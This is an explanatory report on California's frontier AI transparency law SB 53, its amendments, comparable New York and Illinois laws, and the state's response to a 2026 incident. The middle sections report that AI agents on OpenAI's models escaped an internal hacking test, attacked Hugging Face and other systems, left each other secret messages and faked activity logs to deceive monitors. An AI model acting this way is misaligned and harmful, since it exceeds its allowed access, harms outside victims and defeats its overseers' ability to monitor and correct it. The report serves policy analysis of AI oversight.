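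The group pointed to the tobacco industry, which had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. It wanted developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks, and third parties to evaluate that work. It said developers should have to report harmful incidents, and users should be able to. The group also suggested protecting whistleblowers who report a danger in good faith, even if nobody has broken the law, since a company can legally ignore its own safety policy.

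The group doubted that any single threshold for deciding which developers to cover would work for long. It warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small developers can build influential and risky models, as China's DeepSeek had done.

SB 53 was then a smaller bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener expanded it on July 9, 2025, to follow the group's report, according to his office's release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. CalCompute remains in the act but depends on funding from the legislature.

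### Who must comply

The signed text of *Senate Bill No. 53* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run. About 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual choice for training in 2024, would take roughly four months to perform that many operations. Most of the act's duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The definitions don't depend on where a company is based.

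The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
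- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also leaves out lawful federal activity and information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that the revenue threshold did not account for capable models from small companies, and quoted the working group's warning about DeepSeek. They had a point, since a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model and have only the basic duties. The compute threshold may also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

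By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. Only the legislature can make the changes. The department took public comments until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

### The framework

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards the developer applies, its use of outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the people and software overseeing it. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within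 30 days.

The developer must also comply with its own framework, which makes its voluntary commitments legally binding. But the act sets no minimum standard for those commitments and only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic.

Suppose one developer writes in its framework that it will not release a model capable of expert help with biological weapons until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards work. If it releases the model early, it breaks the law. A second developer writes only that it will consider appropriate safeguards. Breaking that promise would be hard to prove, so a cautious lawyer has reason to keep a framework vague. The first developer could also loosen its promise shortly before the release, since the act doesn't forbid this and allows 30 days to publish the change.

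The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could identify a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty to reduce it. That is true if the company promises no safeguards in its framework, but the attorney general can enforce any that it does promise.

Anthropic supported SB 53. It told the legislature that the bill would formalize what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already did, and that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. If Anthropic was right, SB 53 changed little on the day it took effect, and its main benefit would come later, when a developer was tempted to drop a practice. A developer can still drop a practice openly, but it has to explain why.

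### Reports on released models and on internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need only give a website, a contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a model, is enough if it contains this information.

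Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

A transparency report comes too late for risks that arise before release, when a developer may use a model internally for months to write code and run experiments. The working group had warned that sophisticated systems might learn to get around oversight, so it said the state should pay attention to internal use too. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

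The public cannot read these summaries because the act exempts them from the state's public records law. The act also does not require any particular assessment, so how much a developer reports depends on how much assessment it chooses to do.

### Incident reports

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The act lists four kinds of incident, three of which count only if the model has caused actual harm. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

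Business groups complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. The act largely addresses this by requiring only a short, plain statement, which the developer can amend later.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the same secure portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review every report from a developer but may ignore those from the public. Starting January 1, 2027, it must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized report on incidents each year. Because only a handful of companies train frontier models, the office may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep them anonymous.

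### Whistleblowers

A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. It also may not use a contract to prevent these disclosures. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

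The protection is strong in court. Under the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, an employee who sues has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

Few people qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. They cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on another team who happens to find a dangerous result is probably not covered, and neither is an outside contractor hired to attack the model in tests. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

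California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a violation of law, so "illusion" is too strong. Since SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, the engineer can safely report a breach. She has much less protection if she reports a serious danger that the framework doesn't mention, which is close to the case that worried the working group.

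### Penalties

Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on how serious it is. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. It is also liable for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

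A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group. Business groups still considered it excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked that companies get 60 days to fix a violation before being penalized, as Colorado later allowed, but California did not agree. A public lawsuit accusing a developer of lying about safety is probably a bigger deterrent than the penalty.

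The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish basic reports and report incidents. The attorney general might be able to use the state's general law on unfair business practices against them.

### What the bill lost before it passed

The Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0, but amendments in the Assembly weakened it, especially those of September 5, 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of July 2025 describes many of the earlier, stronger provisions.

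| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before the last amendments | SB 53 as signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk was unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer had to explain its decision | Allowed, subject to the developer's own framework |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to do it | Developer had to disclose whether it could | Not mentioned |
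| Independent audits | Required | Required every year from 2030 | Not required |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Part of the general safety duties | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Who could update coverage | Board of Frontier Models | Attorney general | Legislature, on the technology department's advice |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $100 million | $500 million |
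| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The audits were probably the biggest loss. They would have started only in 2030, to give a small auditing industry time to grow, and would have checked only whether developers followed their own protocols. Without them, the state mostly has to rely on what developers report about themselves, unless an employee or outside researcher contradicts it.

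The last amendments strengthened one provision. The July text required developers to write, implement and publish their safety protocols, and the signed version added the words "comply with".

### Accepting a federal standard

The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that tells the office it will follow the federal standard satisfies California's reporting rules by meeting that standard. If the developer then fails to meet that standard, it violates California law. If the federal standard no longer qualifies, the office must withdraw the designation.

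California defers to the federal government here, whereas in Canadian privacy law Ottawa defers to Quebec. The clause lets California remove duplicate paperwork without repealing anything. It also makes a preemption challenge harder, since a developer that can satisfy both governments with one report can hardly argue that it is impossible to obey both. And it could make nonbinding federal guidance enforceable, because a large developer that opts in and then ignores the guidance could owe California up to $1 million. The Assembly committee's staff thought the clause might help lead to a national reporting standard.

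However, a federal standard can qualify even if it doesn't require developers to report to California, so the state might learn of an incident only if the federal government passed the report on. The clause covers only incident reports, so a developer that used it would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports under state law.

The clause has probably had little use so far because there is no federal AI statute. Congress could still displace the whole act, which expressly gives way to federal law that preempts it and to federal contracts that strictly conflict with it. SB 53 in turn displaces any city or county law adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco cannot add such rules for the AI companies based there.

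### Choices left to officials

SB 53 leaves officials to decide many practical questions. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect officials' early decisions to shape how California manages AI risk for years. They write that a government may entrench ineffective rules if it acts too soon, or leave people exposed if it waits. In their view, SB 53 helps by producing evidence for later laws. They examine choices such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how the state should sort what it learns about incidents.

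More detail in a framework makes a broken promise easier to prove. If a developer names its tests and the scores that would stop a release, an outsider can compare them with the results in the system card. But a test chosen in January may be too easy for models released in June, and a full description of a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them. The attorney general will influence how much detail developers include by choosing which vague frameworks to challenge.

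Sorting incident reports may be harder. The Office of Emergency Services is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, and the public can send it reports about any chatbot that behaves strangely. The most important report of the year might describe a model that deceived its developer without hurting anyone, and the simple method of ranking reports by harm done would put it near the bottom. To recognize such a report, the office needs people who understand how developers train and monitor models. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works there. Cuéllar, another co-author, has moved to Anthropic, which the law regulates.

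The report describes the approach as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. That fits the working group's proposal better than the statute. SB 53 neither gives officials a right to inspect models nor requires independent audits, so Americans for Responsible Innovation's criticism describes the law more accurately on this point. Singer, Bateman and colleagues themselves conclude that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research.

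### Proposals to strengthen the act

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Governor Newsom has since signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved organizations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

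On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and to study stronger measures. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations on November 18. They go well beyond disclosure. The state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement.

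SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to undergo independent checks and be able to shut down their models. The new proposal includes both requirements and would also let the state order a shutdown, but these are only recommendations. Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of the legislature voted to speed it up.

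## California's response to the 2026 Hugging Face attack

SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when California officials first had to decide whether it covered a serious incident. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets.

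Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Neither company was acting on a duty under SB 53.

### Whether it was a critical safety incident

Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The act's text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, limits the term to four kinds of event:

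- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or copies them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result. The agents wanted the answers to their test, not weights, and nobody was hurt.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, so this was the right kind of event. But it came nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
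- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is hurt as a result. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in any ordinary sense of the phrase, but again without injuries.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

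Only the deception clause could plausibly have applied. Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. In July, the agents might simply have used every means they could find to finish their task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation in late August that provided better evidence. The agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents, faking them looks a lot like deception.

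The exception for evaluations is narrower than some early coverage suggested. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excluded the kind of test OpenAI was running. On Arnold and Llerena's closer reading, the exception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI.

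Arnold and Llerena considered the remaining condition, which concerns catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The attack did limited financial damage, and stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties. But hundreds of agents had worked together to break into a company that nobody had told them to attack, and the same abilities could do far more harm in a hospital's network. The act does not define how large an increase in risk must be to count as "material", so a developer that would rather not report can usually find a reason not to.

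### Why the state received no mandatory report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Since nobody had died or been injured, his answer must have depended on the deception clause. He testified before METR and Redwood published their findings, but the office did not change its position afterwards. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

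That description of the act is fair, but it also shows the act's flaw. Under the deception clause, a developer must judge whether its model was deceptive, and how much more dangerous the world has become, before it knows whether it has to file a report. Arnold and Llerena point out that reports are meant to help people make those judgments. They would have developers report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or expose a failure of safeguards, even if no one has been hurt. They would also let officials revise the list of reportable events by regulation.

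The state would have learned little from a mandatory report anyway, because SB 53 requires not much more than the date and a brief summary. In July outsiders wanted to know how secure the test environment had been, how OpenAI had found out about the attack and whether there had been earlier warnings. Officials would have needed investigative powers to get those answers, and Arnold and Llerena recommend giving them those powers.

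A duty to report would not have brought this attack to light much sooner, because Hugging Face noticed it and OpenAI disclosed it publicly within days. The duty matters more when the victim does not notice or stays silent. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, when agents hijacked a German website, but Reuters did not connect the company to those agents until September. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents either.

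Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot easily check.

The attack revived the argument over SB 1047, the stronger bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local he believed it would have covered the attack. He is probably right about its reporting requirement. Developers would have had 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured, and such incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack, though Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode,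 thinks mandatory audits and safeguards could have helped.

Eight members of Congress from California had urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling its concerns "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret it. Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate these risks.

### The Midas Project's allegations

SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI twice in 2026 of failing to do so.

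The Midas Project's February complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

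OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if its hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Calvin, who had also read the documents, did not find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

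It is hard to say who would win this argument in court. A judge might hold OpenAI to the ordinary meaning of its words, but courts are often reluctant to penalize someone for breaking an unclear rule. This uncertainty illustrates the weakness of letting developers write their own rules. OpenAI wrote the safeguard requirement, decided what it meant and judged whether the model met it.

The September complaint is simpler and concerns a separate Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May to comply with SB 53. The company said it would assess every new model for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign a risk tier from one to three for each danger. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June,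 GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework instead. That framework does not include loss of control, a danger to which the Hugging Face attack had just drawn wide attention. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

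That reply does not really answer the complaint. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. That requirement applies even if, as OpenAI might say, it assigned the tiers privately and never promised to publish them. If OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control, it probably should have published a summary. If it did not assess that risk, it seems to have broken its own framework.

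The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would total $3 million for the three releases, or $12 million if a court counted each missing tier separately. After the February complaint, the attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December, the office had apparently announced no action on either complaint.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

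On August 21, a month after admitting responsibility for the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the act to cover models still in training or under evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. They would also need stronger cybersecurity throughout development to keep models from getting around the developers' own controls.

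OpenAI's definition would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents reached customer datasets. It would not have covered the agents' attack that summer on OpenAI's own research systems, because that attack had no outside victim. It might not have covered the hijacking of the German website unless the agents compromised confidential information. The reported request was also mainly for monitoring. A developer can monitor its models carefully without telling the state anything, so California would need a matching duty to report.

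OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, so its change of position attracted suspicion. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an argument by Darren Kimura, chief executive of the software company AI Squared, that expensive rules could form a "moat" around established developers. A start-up would need more safety staff, monitoring technology and internal policies, all of which slow development. OpenAI had said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A year earlier, it had warned Newsom about burdening small companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

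Kimura's charge is weaker than it sounds, as long as California keeps SB 53's thresholds. Most of the act's duties apply only to large frontier developers such as Google and Anthropic, which can afford to monitor their training runs. The charge would be much stronger if the new duties also applied to smaller frontier developers or the legislature lowered the revenue threshold. Kimura accepted that a rule could both help OpenAI against its rivals and be necessary for safety.

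OpenAI may have gained more in reputation than in market share. The request let it appear responsible after an embarrassing failure and carried little risk, because the legislature was about to finish its work for the year. Calvin remembered how OpenAI had behaved while the legislature considered SB 53 and found its talk of supporting the act "a little funny", but he welcomed the request. He thought it helped for OpenAI to say that a model can be dangerous before its release, because many policymakers had not yet grasped this.

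### What the legislature did next

The session ended on August 31, ten days after OpenAI's post, apparently without an amendment to SB 53. Newsom instead signed the two bills on AI auditing on September 9. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the main one, confirmed its enactment in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, which his office posted on the Senate's website.

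That bill, SB 813, is now chapter 179 of California's statutes for 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set out how an auditor can become an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise and its independence from the companies it assesses. An auditor may charge those companies market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and funding.

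No developer has to hire one of these auditors. If someone later sues over harm caused by a model, an auditor's assessment of it under a recognized standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the original bill would instead have made developers immune from civil claims for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. That immunity would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification, and perhaps to look for the most lenient certifier.

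McNerney introduced SB 813 more than a year before the attack, so it was not written in response. The bill also would not solve the main problem with the outside investigation, because a state-approved auditor would have no right to see more than the developer chose to show it. According to Mission Local, OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, and the two groups agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

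From 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from carrying out covered audits, which examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably count. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

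Newsom went further on September 18 by issuing *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which led to November's recommendations on mandatory testing and shutdown powers. In the order, he cited AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security protocols. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived the "kill switch" Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

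The Assembly held another hearing on SB 53 in late October. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session. That month Anthropic had written to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. This power would be much stronger than anything in SB 53, which lets courts fine a developer for breaking its own framework but doesn't expressly authorize them to stop a dangerous training run.

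By December, Newsom planned to save time with an order letting agencies start preparing to carry out new AI rules before the legislature passed them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

California senators introduced the first bills on December 7. The package would temporarily halt work on self-improving AI, set safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta joined a state senator in presenting a bill to slow AI development. By then, Bonta was already using much older laws against OpenAI.

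### The attorney general's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on September 30. On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes claims under two general laws, one on unfair competition and the other on public nuisance.

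The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta's main argument under it is that OpenAI misled people about safety. The company had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight. But he alleges that it deliberately removed safeguards during experiments, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. A public prosecutor has to show only that the statements were likely to deceive, not that any customer lost money. OpenAI could reply that some of its assurances were too general to mislead anyone.

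A public nuisance is something that interferes with a right shared by a community. Traditional examples are a blocked road or a polluted river, but California courts have sometimes accepted broader claims. In 2017 an appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments threaten any system connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them. He has to show a continuing danger, beyond the events of one week in July, which is probably why the complaint also lists later discoveries, including attacks on foreign government databases that held health information.

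According to Xinhua, OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The total may include minor cases, since "loss of control" has no settled meaning. Even so, a subpoena revealed within weeks that more than 50 incidents had gone undisclosed, whereas SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report even the attack on Hugging Face.

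Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation. He says the company sent little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and that he should have received much more. A lawsuit gives him stronger powers to obtain documents and testimony, which may be one reason he sued so soon.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. He also said the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office, which contradicts the complaint. Other laboratories have disclosed similar incidents, but that is a better reason to sue or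 regulate them too than to excuse OpenAI.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger. He also wants the company to return any money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. The civil penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents against two defendants, the total could reach only $400,000.

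The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, but the total was high because the company had distributed so many misleading materials. The court orders probably matter more to both sides than the penalties, since a judge could tell OpenAI how to isolate and monitor its experiments.

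### Why the suit does not rely on SB 53

The complaint does not list SB 53 among the laws Bonta is suing under, even though some of his allegations closely match what the act forbids. He alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would violate SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework. He also describes models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which resembles the deception clause that the Office of Emergency Services thought the attack did not satisfy.

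He may have thought the older laws gave him a better case. To win under SB 53, he would have to prove that a specific promise in the framework was broken, or persuade a judge that an incident was reportable even though the responsible state office had said it was not. The act provides for penalties but not the kind of court order he wants. He could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of another law as an unlawful business practice.

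General laws have another advantage for a state under federal pressure. Because they apply to every business, a federal statute aimed at state AI laws might well not affect them. But they give developers little guidance. Public nuisance law doesn't specify how secure a test environment has to be, and if a judge decides the question for OpenAI, the order will not bind its competitors.

Bonta also has some leverage from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. A nonprofit had controlled OpenAI since its founding, and the attorney general supervises charitable assets in California, so OpenAI negotiated with Bonta before it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the new corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The agreement with Bonta lets the foundation's safety committee halt a release or require the company to reduce risks. On safety questions,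 the company's directors must consider its mission and not its shareholders' profits.

Bonta could argue that the July attack shows a failure to keep those promises, and could ask how the safety committee responded to the warnings in May. But he has not made that a separate claim, so the agreement seems secondary in this case. The committee's power over releases would have been little help in July, because the agents came from an internal test. However, the suit names both the foundation and the company as defendants, so a court order could bind the committee's parent organization as well as the business it is supposed to oversee.

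## The New York and Illinois frontier laws

Two more states had enacted frontier laws by the time California officials had to apply SB 53 to the Hugging Face attack. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, ten days before Hugging Face announced the breach. Both laws now share most of their wording with SB 53, but New York's began as a much tougher bill.

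### The bill New York passed

The RAISE Act was modeled on SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025). State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. The Senate's first version, from March 2025, provided for audit reports and employee protections, but the sponsors dropped both before the two houses passed the bill on June 12.

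The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's output, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The duties fell on any developer that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. The bill had no revenue threshold, so it would have applied to a well-funded start-up with no customers, a kind of company that SB 53 mostly does not cover.

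Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, set up appropriate safeguards and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers would have faced penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could also have sought an injunction.

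The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, which it defined much as SB 1047 had. An incident could count even if nobody was hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified.

### What Hochul changed

The legislature did not send the bill to Governor Kathy Hochul until December. The technology industry lobbied against it, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025), and Hochul proposed replacing its text with the exact wording of California's weaker law. Legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in, according to *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (Route Fifty, 2025).

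In her approval message, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote the message and conclude that her changes considerably weakened the bill. Her objection was fair for terms such as "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards", which the bill left undefined, but her amendments removed the duties instead of defining the terms.

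New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it the following year. Hochul signed the June text of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and the agreed amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The June text, which was tougher, was due to take effect 90 days after it became law. On a literal count, it was therefore in force for about a week in March, though nobody seems to have tried to enforce it.

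The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It does not ban releasing dangerous models and has no clause on distillation. Its maximum penalties are a tenth of those the legislature first approved. Its penalties section no longer mentions injunctions, though the attorney general could probably still seek one under New York's general law against persistent illegality in business.

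New York's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident now match California's almost word for word. New York therefore also copied California's narrow list of reportable incidents, which the Hugging Face attack later showed to be a weakness.

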